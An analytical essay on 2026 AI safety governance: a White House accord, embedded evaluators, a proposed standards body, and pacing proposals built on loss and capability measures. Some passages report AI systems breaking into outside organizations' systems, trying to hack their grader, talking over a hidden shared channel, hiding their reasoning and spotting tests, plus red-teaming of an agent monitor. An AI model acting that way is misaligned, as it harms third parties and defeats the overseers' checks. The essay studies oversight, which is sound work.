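| **Internal controls** | Monitoring of its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks | Announce a process by December 31, 2026; have minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027 |
| **Internal team** | Staff who check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | Form the team by December 31, 2026 |
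| **Outside auditor** | An independent auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work | Hire the auditor by December 31, 2026 |
| **Board committee** | Independent directors who receive both sets of reports and make sure the company fixes the problems | Aim to meet by January 31, 2027 to review compliance |

The first layer also covers models that hack into computer systems in ways nobody intended. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, links this wording to recent disclosures by three signatories. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models entered other organizations' systems without authorization, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed tests in which models reached beyond their test environments.

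The dates make the Accord easier to check. In November, a signatory that had done nothing could still claim to be preparing, but from January anyone can ask it who its auditor is. Oddly, the companies must hire auditors a month before they must have minimum standards for the controls those auditors will examine. They also have only four weeks to hire them, so a company that doesn't already work with an evaluator will probably begin with a narrow audit.

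Mondaq's legal analysis *Trump's AI Accord* points out that the Accord has no penalties and assigns no agency to supervise it. It adds that the Accord doesn't define independence, set qualifications for auditors, prescribe a test method or require anyone to publish the results. A company could therefore choose an auditor that depends on it for other business, limit the audit to a few controls and keep an unfavorable report private. It would still comply with the Accord if it fixed the problems in the report.

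Mondaq argues that a loosely worded duty to have effective controls and independent tests may stay useful longer than detailed technical rules, because the technology changes so quickly. Banks and manufacturers already use the same chain of management controls, internal checks, outside tests and board oversight. But under the Accord, an auditor will check each company against controls that the company designed, whereas an accountant checks a company's books against accounting rules that the company did not write.

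An unpublished audit also does little to support an agreement between competitors. If Meta's auditor reports only to Meta's board, Google can't learn from the audit whether Meta is keeping its word, and has no more reason than before to keep its own. Even published audits would be hard to compare if each auditor used a different method. The signatories did promise to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, and the text leaves open whether its four layers could become law.

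### Evaluators inside the companies

On September 12, Amodei and Altman both promised to host embedded evaluators. These evaluators could be a much stronger version of the Accord's third layer, because they stay at the company instead of examining a model or documents for a few weeks.

In September, Anthropic named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting company Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. The two had not yet settled what Faculty could see or how it would report its findings. In mid-October, Anthropic gave employee-level access to six people from the non-profit METR. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that the six have company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged documents or the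 design of the models.

Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require METR to remove narrowly defined kinds of information. METR may publicly disagree with a removal, without revealing what it removed. Anthropic has encouraged its employees to talk to METR as they would to colleagues who work on alignment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

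METR is the only evaluator with this much access. Anthropic is developing two lower levels of access. Evaluators at the lowest level carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Under these terms, SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators at the middle level receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to the same kind of redactions as METR. Anthropic is also in talks with Hugging Face, the company whose systems an OpenAI model broke into.

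The lowest level is hard to reconcile with Amodei's September statement that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Anthropic told Reuters that it reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators while they learn how its models work and build a relationship with the company. New evaluators may well make mistakes, but Anthropic could correct those if it had the right to comment on drafts, without having the power to block a report.

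OpenAI has let outsiders in for short periods, much less than the lasting access Altman promised. One employee from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new weaknesses, according to METR. A METR employee had done similar work at Anthropic in the spring, with similar results.

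### How independent are the evaluators?

The companies choose their evaluators and control what the evaluators see, so an evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to soften its criticism. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

Negotiations in October gave some support to this worry. The Indian Express reported that on October 5 Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets. Anthropic's position had apparently softened within three days. Anthropic replied that the description did not fit all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. Reuters saw a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. How much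 this restriction matters depends on who decides what is confidential, since information about a model's design can also be evidence about its risks.

The fear of leaks is reasonable. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for accessing publicly available models and had later probed its systems. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but an organization with staff inside several developers would be an attractive target.

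Outside investigators also depend, less obviously, on developers' willingness to invite them, and this affected METR and Redwood's report on the Hugging Face break-in. The investigators had planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but they noticed gaps in the data and ended up spending six days there over three visits. OpenAI provided a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. The investigators changed the report's structure and tone after hearing OpenAI's comments, but said they had removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the confidential information OpenAI had redacted. They also acknowledged that they had worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this had affected how they wrote and edited the report. Better contract terms would not remove that pressure, because developers would still be free to invite nobody.

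Still, evaluators have published criticism of the companies they evaluate. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report about AI that automates AI research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how its models were used. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and the way it framed its questions. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR more access than it gave any other evaluator. This is evidence against the suspicion that Anthropic rewards only praise, though one case doesn't prove that every critic would fare as well.

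More than 100 researchers and heads of organizations tried to set a minimum standard in an open letter of September 18, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, and by October there were more than 200. They want evaluators to

- have full editorial control and no other significant business with the company,
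- come from several organizations with different expertise,
- publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and be able to speak directly to the company's board,
- have protection from retaliation, including funding that continues after an unflattering report, and
- see what the company's senior risk assessors see, except for sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties.

METR's arrangement with Anthropic comes fairly close to meeting the letter's conditions. METR can't see the design of the models, a restriction that goes beyond the letter's exceptions unless Anthropic's own risk assessors can't see it either. METR also has some financial security, having raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August. Whether Faculty meets the first condition depends on what other business its owner, Accenture, does with Anthropic.

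Independence doesn't guarantee a thorough audit. Jacob Krell, of the security company Suzu Labs, argued in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people can't audit a frontier developer. They would have to read an employee's share of internal documents while designing their own tests, and would miss whatever they didn't have time to examine. Anthropic compares its evaluators to bank examiners, but Krell pointed out that bank examiners work in teams and follow a process developed over decades. A bank also can't choose its examiners or dismiss them. John Strand, who owns another security company, called the arrangement exactly the kind of oversight people had been asking for. Both can be right, because six people with this access will learn far more than outsiders could but still leave much of the company unexamined.

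The tests are another weak point. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to ensure results mean much outside the specific settings where researchers tested the model. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford University, added that results become less accurate when testers move from a single model to groups of AI agents working together, because many more things can vary. So even an honest auditor with full access may be unable to tell a board that a system is safe.

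### From Hassabis's proposal to SAFA

METR has already run something close to a common test. Between February 16 and March 16, 2026, it assessed the risk that AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would act against their developers' wishes. Each company gave it access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. OpenAI had withheld its models' raw reasoning from Anthropic when the two companies tested each other's models, so it was evidently willing to share more with a neutral evaluator than with a rival. But the pilot was voluntary, and a company that disliked the method could stay out of the next one. Such comparisons might also become harder if developers barred evaluators from working at two companies at once, an idea the developers have discussed.

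In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed that the United States set up a permanent body to test the most powerful AI systems before release. He wrote that the industry would probably provide most of the money because the body would need world-class specialists and a lot of computing power. He compared it to FINRA, the American stockbrokers' regulator.

The White House considered a public-private regulator and drafted an executive order, but the plan stalled. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by The Information, attributes this to public opposition from Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. Stan mentions only a lack of support inside the administration. Officials then reportedly told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government became more involved.

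That request removed much of what makes FINRA effective. American law requires almost every stockbroker that deals with the public to join FINRA, so these brokers cannot avoid its rules without leaving the business. FINRA can fine or expel its members, and a government agency supervises it. The three developers now plan a body without government oversight and have not said what it could do to a member that broke its rules. Unless a law or large customers made membership necessary, a developer could avoid the rules by not joining.

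The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that it was working with Google and Anthropic on a standards body based on Hassabis's idea. Most other details come from unnamed sources. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026), published on September 24, reported that the companies hoped to launch the body, SAFA, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. None of the three appears to have announced a launch by early December, so SAFA is best treated as a plan, with no members or rules yet.

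If the plan goes ahead, SAFA would supply much of what the Accord leaves out. According to 李, it would support outside tests of models before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, and certify auditors. It would also spell out how developers should carry out the voluntary promises they have already made. This last task may be especially useful because some companies disclosed little about keeping their 2023 promises to the White House.

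The organizers had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. A center in the US Commerce Department already does some of this work, but ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports concerns in the industry that the center lacks the expertise and money to test increasingly complex systems. Some members of the working group wanted SAFA to run its own tests in addition to the center's, but it was unclear how the two would divide the work.

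It was also undecided which models would need assessment; SAFA would set the benchmarks to determine that. Meta and many developers of open models were not expected to be in the first round, but could come under the standards later if their models became capable enough. At first, then, the three founders would mostly be regulating themselves, and would pay for testing while some competitors did not.

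SAFA might also struggle to find leaders without ties to the companies or their auditors. The candidates for scientific adviser reportedly included Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Both know the subject very well, but Barnes would be advising a body that might certify METR, and Christiano would be advising a body that would set standards for OpenAI. The working group had not formally approached everyone on its list, so it is possible that neither will be involved.

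### Why Meta signed the Accord but opposes coordination

Zuckerberg signed the Accord the same month he rejected calls for industry-wide coordination on safety standards. The two positions are compatible because the Accord leaves each company in charge of its own controls. Meta can write its own minimum standards, choose its own auditor and decide which directors receive the report. It has promised to meet with the other signatories about standards, but not to adopt the ones the majority prefers. Zuckerberg also holds most of Meta's shareholder votes, so even an independent board committee would find it hard to overrule him.

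SAFA, a body designed by three of Meta's competitors, could take some of these decisions away from Meta, such as which of its models need testing, who is qualified to test them and which incidents it must report. The competitors could also write standards that suit closed models better than the open ones Meta is developing, for example by requiring a developer to monitor how people use a model after release.

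Meta doesn't seem to object to outside scrutiny as such, since it took part in METR's pilot. According to ETV Bharat, Meta says each company should take responsibility for the safety of its own products, without a private or public body governing them all. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg has also argued that developers already have strong natural incentives to move at a safe pace. Huang, who signed for Nvidia, similarly calls AI safety an engineering problem that companies should solve themselves.

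Companies have incentives to prevent harm, but these are weakest when the victims are strangers, as they were when AI agents got into other organizations' systems. The developers involved, including Meta, already had every natural incentive to prevent those incidents.

### Who writes the rules?

Smaller developers have a different complaint. In September, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to the leading companies deciding what they are and whose interests they protect. People in the industry also worried that SAFA could become a barrier to entry and leave some competitors, especially developers of open models, without a say in the standards. Whether such a body would also break antitrust law is a separate question.

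The usual reply is that only the most capable models would need assessment, so a small company would pay nothing until it built one. This addresses the worry about expense better than the worry about power, because a company below the threshold today may cross it in a year and then have to follow rules that its established competitors wrote without it. SAFA could reduce this problem by giving smaller developers seats on the committee that sets the thresholds, but the organizers had not settled how membership would work.

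Hassabis's argument about money is stronger. Testing frontier models requires specialists whom developers pay extremely well, and a government agency may not be able to compete for them. But industry funding doesn't require industry control. Drug companies' fees fund much of the US Food and Drug Administration's review of their products, but the companies don't write its rules. A public body could charge AI developers in the same way.

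Other critics doubt that the industry should police itself at all. Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation is not enough for AI. The open letter on embedded evaluators, whose signatories include Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League and Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, calls for enforceable conditions. It also presents embedded evaluators as an addition to wider public transparency and access for independent researchers. This matters because a developer with six chosen evaluators on site might otherwise feel entitled to refuse everyone else. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum was skeptical of SAFA for another reason, saying that companies and policymakers sometimes create new bodies to respond to public concern.

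The three developers can fairly reply that they asked for federal oversight first and turned to self-regulation when the White House plan stalled. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) has since proposed a law that would cover auditing and embedded evaluators. Such a law would address much of the criticism about enforcement and would apply to companies that never joined SAFA. It would not settle who writes the tests, and small developers could still complain if lawmakers copied standards the largest companies had drafted.

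Meanwhile, the companies keep signing general statements. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft are among the signatories of the Dumfries House Principles, ten principles for responsible development that grew out of a meeting hosted by King Charles (LaCasse, *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*). In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the AI Security Institute, a British government body, offered to help developers work out shared technical practices that could later become formal standards. The institute doesn't intend to make these practices compulsory, so a company could ignore them. But it has three years' experience testing frontier models and doesn't compete with the companies that build them.

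## Can they agree to slow down?

The leading developers have not agreed to slow down. In 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI spoke in favor of pacing, or limiting how fast AI capabilities advance so that safety work can keep up. Anthropic and OpenAI also delayed some of their work. But neither has promised the other to wait, and they disagree about how to measure what they would be limiting.

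### Two early designs

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project was careful, shared OpenAI's values and came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. AGI here means AI that can do most work at least as well as people. OpenAI feared that the last stage of work on AGI would become a race with no time for precautions. A typical trigger for the promise would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

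OpenAI's charter promised that the company would join a careful rival that was close to success. A leader can take more time if its closest rival joins it, so the promise could have slowed a race without anyone agreeing on a speed. It also went further than anything the leading developers have offered since. But OpenAI alone would judge whether a rival was careful enough and close enough to success, and the second judgment depended on a forecast about the next two years, which is easy to dispute. Euronews (2026) reported that the new principles OpenAI published in April 2026 leave out the promise. The charter seems to have stayed on OpenAI's website, so it is unclear whether the promise still holds.

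Other early proposals asked all developers to stop at the same time. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with threats to human survival, called on them to pause training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no developer paused. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that no developer could be confident the others would pause too.

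Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a more precise scheme the same year, known as coordinated pausing, in which a failed safety test triggers the pause. Felstead describes three versions. In the loosest, each developer decides for itself whether to pause, under public pressure. In the strictest, the developers sign an agreement with each other. Between these is a version in which each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor. With three companies, it would work roughly like this:

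1. The auditor tests company A's new model for dangerous capabilities, and the model fails.
2. Company A stops further work on the model.
3. The auditor notifies companies B and C, which stop developing similar models.
4. The companies investigate the dangerous capability and develop safeguards against it.
5. Work resumes at all three companies once the models meet safety thresholds that the scheme defined in advance.

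OpenAI went through something like this alone with its Astra model in August 2026. Under coordinated pausing, Anthropic and Google would also have had to stop work on similar models, and OpenAI could not have decided for itself that its safeguards were good enough.

The third step is probably the hardest. The companies need a common way to tell which models are similar, and each has to accept that a competitor's failed test can stop its own work. A company about to be overtaken might welcome a failed test that also stopped its rival. Whether competitors may lawfully agree to such a pause is a separate problem.

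### A conditional offer

Anthropic came closest to offering a coordinated pause. In June 2026 its research institute published an essay on recursive self-improvement, the process by which AI systems help build more capable successors. Anthropic wrote, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if there were a way to verify that other developers at or near the frontier had done the same. The essay appears to be *When AI builds itself*. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark co-wrote that piece, which came out on June 4, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches.

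The pause would happen only if several well-resourced developers in more than one country stopped under the same terms and each checked that the others had stopped. They would also need to agree on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Tech Trenches called the offer to pause "a pledge that never has to be kept", because at least one rival would always refuse.

That is a fair reading of the wording, since "we expect" is a forecast of Anthropic's behavior, not a commitment. But a company in an assurance game would say much the same thing, because it wants to cooperate only if the others do. The offer would test Anthropic's intentions if somebody built the means of verification, but until then the company gives up nothing by making it.

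### The proposals of 2026

In July, employees of the leading AI developers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI research. Their open letter had 1,224 signatures when Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet, so people could sign without agreeing on how great the danger was or when to act. This probably explains the wide support, but it also means the endorsements committed neither company to anything.

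The break-in at Hugging Face that month made the subject more urgent. According to Amodei, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, without being asked to, and also tried to hack the system grading them. Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, adds that OpenAI's models had been able to use what amounted to a shared message board during months of training, and that OpenAI noticed only after the break-in.

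The incident did minimal economic damage, but Amodei worries that a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That forecast is speculative. The incident better supports the narrower claim that a leading developer can fail to notice what its own models are doing.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, drew a similar conclusion in his September 6 essay *An Alien Mind*. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, he argued that no laboratory should keep scaling up at full speed. He thinks reading models' written reasoning is becoming a less reliable way to oversee them, partly because models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and at thinking without writing anything down.

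Amodei published a three-step plan six days later. First, developers would accept embedded evaluators, who could verify any later promises about the pace of development. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law made this difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments, including China's. The steps need not happen strictly in that order.

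He also said he had not supported a pause in 2023 because the models of that time could not deceive people or act on their own to any significant degree, so researchers would have had little to study. Current models do both, and he believes another year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk of disaster.

The other leaders responded quickly. "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," Altman wrote, as quoted in Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*. Goertzel (2026) writes in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"* that Elon Musk also supported the call, and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported it more cautiously.

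On November 30 Amodei and OpenAI's leaders each published more detailed ideas. Amodei outlined a law with five parts: risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and a power to pace the frontier as a whole. A company would have to assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it, using it internally, or selling it. Under the last part, the government could block a model that reached a set level of capability if safety and security had not improved to match.

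The speed limit is the most original part. Amodei proposes that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones, and a government agency could lengthen the wait. He wants to prevent a chain in which each model builds the next without human understanding. He doesn't want to forbid ordinary tasks that developers already use AI for, such as writing code to filter data.

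OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposes limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. They argue that people could be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding. The limits could rise as safety methods improved and as people became more capable. A developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit. For the first limit, these should concern how well people can monitor the model.

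Amodei's waiting period would restrict how quickly one model contributes to the next, while OpenAI's limits would cap how capable a model may be at a given stage of safety research. The two could operate together. OpenAI's proposal is less complete, with no figure for any limit, no timetable and no body to enforce it. Altman called it "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

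### What the companies have done

Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building a language model, when it learns to predict enormous amounts of text. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if safety progress was unsatisfactory, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. He considers six weeks substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

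The company is also using the time to reassign staff. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers have moved from capabilities work to safety, security and monitoring teams, and that more than 100 other employees are following them. But smaller-scale research continues and will make up some of the lost progress.

Anthropic has also adopted a short version of the waiting period as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research meant to make future models more capable. Work on alignment and security is exempt.

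The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimates that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of the delay's length (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because the delay happens only once and researchers keep improving their methods during it.

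A waiting period has a larger effect because it applies again with each new model. The group's median estimates assume that developers would keep it up for as long as AI is taking over AI research.

| Waiting period | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| **14 days (Anthropic's experiment)** | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
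| **60 to 90 days (Amodei's proposed law)** | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The figures for the proposed law also assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers even small improvements to an AI model, which Lifland calls generous. A 14-day rule may do more than a delay three times as long. But all of these estimates come from one group's model of a process that nobody has observed yet, so the order of the measures is more trustworthy than the exact numbers.

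OpenAI has made sacrifices too. In September, after the partial pauses around Astra in the summer, it paused training and testing of its strongest models while it worked on safety and security. It said this set it back against its competitors, but it did not announce how long the pause lasted.

Outsiders can check very little of this. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining begins, and that Anthropic decides when its safety work is sufficient. Anthropic also draws the line between capabilities research and safety research. Amodei suggested that an evaluator could judge that line, but did not say that anyone would check the 14 days. The delay has some independent support because Anthropic had already mentioned it in the prospectus for its share sale in October, where a false statement would bring legal trouble.

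Neither company made its pause conditional on the other's or asked for anything in return. OpenAI complained that it makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards.

### What would a limit measure?

OpenAI wants to base a common limit mainly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or word fragment). The test compares these probabilities with the token that comes next in text the model was not trained on.

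The usual way to calculate a model's loss, also called log-perplexity, is to take the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct token, average the results and reverse the sign. A lower loss is better. For example, if the model gave two correct tokens probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, its loss is (0.69 + 2.08) ÷ 2, or about 1.39. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, which is 4 in this example. This means that, on average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely tokens.

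OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which Pachocki published on November 22, reports the loss of the company's models on its internal code. GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99, and GPT-4 about 0.91. OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics when their loss reached about 0.76. If these figures use natural logarithms, the typical probability a model assigned to the correct token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% at the time of the mathematical results. Small improvements in this measure can evidently accompany very large changes in what a model can do.

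Pachocki expects more transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. He therefore proposes that developers commit not to cross a common limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until their ability to monitor AI reaches a specific milestone. One possible milestone is a successor to reading models' written reasoning. He likes perplexity because it has stayed informative for years, while ordinary tests become useless once models master them.

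Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on December 4. He published Anthropic's loss curve and said he was eager to collaborate. But *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) argues that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The main one is that it doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. This stage can make a model far more capable while its pretraining loss stays the same.

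Kaplan used OpenAI's models to demonstrate this. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports the scores below, which come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of what finished models can do.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | About 0.904 | 127 |
| **o1** | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| **o3** | 0.902 | 149 |
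| **GPT-4.5** | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at a loss of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. Anthropic's models showed the same pattern. Three versions of Claude Sonnet scored 130, 133 and 140 at almost identical losses.

Kaplan also thinks companies could game the measure. A developer could stop pretraining just short of the limit and rely more on reinforcement learning, which might make its models less safe. If the rewards are badly designed, a model can learn to maximize its score instead of doing the task. In Anthropic's recent automated tests, models with more pretraining behaved somewhat better. But Kaplan warned that more capable models are better at noticing when someone is testing them, which makes such results harder to interpret.

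In *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Faisal (2026) proposes combining a capability index for finished models, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. For models that outsiders cannot use, embedded auditors would check the figures.

Kaplan seems clearly right about the years from 2023 to 2025. Mowshowitz observed in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's pretraining loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI's products improved enormously in that time. But loss has fallen quickly in 2026, so the measure may be more useful now. Pachocki had also listed as one of its weaknesses that it omits later training, and had asked for other measurements alongside it. The two scientists disagree more about emphasis than about whether to have limits.

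To agree to slow down, developers would still have to choose which measure to limit. Suppose that GPT-4.5 and o3 had belonged to different companies. A loss limit of 0.88 would have stopped only the company with GPT-4.5, and a capability limit of 145 would have stopped only the company with o3. Each company would have had a reason to prefer the limit that stopped its rival, and each could have followed that limit while accusing the other of racing ahead.

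Even if companies agreed to use loss as a shared measure, they would need a shared test, because each company currently calculates loss on its own text and in its own units. A loss of 0.76 at OpenAI therefore cannot be compared directly with the same figure at Anthropic. Computing power is easier to count, but it has become a poor guide to a model's ability. Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, many fewer than outsiders had assumed. Lifland's group would instead cap the computing power that companies devote to AI research as a whole, so nobody would need to judge how capable each model is.

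The companies did make some progress by publishing these curves. Developers almost never reveal such data, which help competitors see how far ahead or behind they are. Anthropic published its own curves within two weeks of OpenAI's.

### The case against a slowdown

The most common objection is that if American companies wait, Chinese developers may catch up and face no similar restraint. Amodei rejects a full pause for this reason, but he estimates the American lead at 6 to 12 months and thinks export controls can help preserve it. By Lifland's figures, the proposed waiting period would delay the automation of AI research by about two months, which is within that lead. A slowdown of several years would outlast the lead, so it would need China's agreement.

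That agreement looks distant. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the state-run Global Times described Amodei's September plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. The plan partly invites this response, because Amodei asks for China's cooperation on safety but would keep the chip restrictions that China resents. The US and Chinese governments have at least taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

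Other critics distrust the companies' motives. Karpf (2026) wrote in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei was "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO", referring to the company's sale of shares in November. Tech Trenches observes that Anthropic's warnings have repeatedly come around the time of a product launch or a round of financing, and the company's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the training delay. Index funds also had to buy the shares that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

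The best answer to this suspicion is to make rules that don't depend on anyone's sincerity. Karpf notes that bank supervisors are effective because the government can impose serious penalties, and Amodei now agrees that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". A law with outside evaluators would bind Anthropic even if its motives were entirely commercial. But critics have reason to read any such law closely. According to Tech Trenches, a draft bill that Anthropic promoted in October would have let the government seek to halt a model only in extreme cases and overridden some state rules. Amodei's November outline, however, supports stronger state laws.

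Limits could also entrench the leaders. A company that has just raised $81 billion can afford government tests, resident evaluators and a three-month wait more easily than a smaller company trying to catch up. However, the proposed law would apply only at or near the frontier, and a capability limit stops whichever company reaches it first. Competitors could then narrow the gap while the leader worked on safeguards. Entrenchment is a greater danger if a small company has to repeat expensive safety work the leaders have already done.

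Lifland has the opposite complaint, that the proposals are too weak and too late. He supports the waiting period but wants a longer one, and would prefer to pause AI research and development as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate an international slowdown. He disagrees with Amodei mainly about how much time safety research needs. Amodei thinks a year or two could make a great difference, while Lifland expects that making the risk very small will take many years. If Lifland is right, a domestic slowdown of a few months achieves little by itself.

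A modest rule could still be a useful beginning. Lifland sees some value in Anthropic's 14-day experiment as practice, and a company that has learned to work with a short wait can lengthen it. His group, AI Futures Project, had argued in August in *How to pace the US frontier* that it may be good to start with domestic rules. The risk is that a small measure becomes a substitute for a larger one. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz worries in particular that companies could file the required risk reports without changing much.

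The US government has not supported a slowdown. President Trump rejected the idea in September, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto. The White House Accord that he signed later that month sets no limit on the pace of development. Altman has suggested that the signatories use the accord's promise to develop common standards to start discussing perplexity. The companies could then work on a measure without the president's support for a limit. Amodei's waiting period needs a law to bind every frontier developer, but his outline named no bill or sponsor in Congress.

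## What makes agreement feasible on one topic and not on another?

Agreement is easiest on topics where a company gains little by breaking the agreement. Rivals can then agree without much trust and without inspecting each other. As the gain from cheating grows, an agreement depends more on verification, outside pressure and the companies' expectation that they will deal with each other for years. AI developers can't rely on that expectation, because some of them think AI may soon start to improve itself.

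### Five factors that favor cooperation

Askell and colleagues identify five factors that make cooperation between AI companies more likely. One is trust, or how likely a company thinks its rival is to cooperate. The other four are the payoffs for the possible outcomes. In the assurance game, a company gets 4 if both firms keep an agreement, 3 if only it breaks the agreement, 2 if both do, and 0 if only its rival does.

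Suppose company A thinks company B will keep the agreement with probability *p*. A's expected payoff is 4*p* if it keeps the agreement and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2, if it breaks it. Keeping the agreement is at least as good when 4*p* ≥ *p* + 2, which means *p* must be at least 2/3. A company that thinks its rival is only 50% likely to comply will therefore break the agreement, even though it would prefer that both keep it.

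The heads of two leading developers have described preferences like these. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked in January 2026 whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. He replied, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

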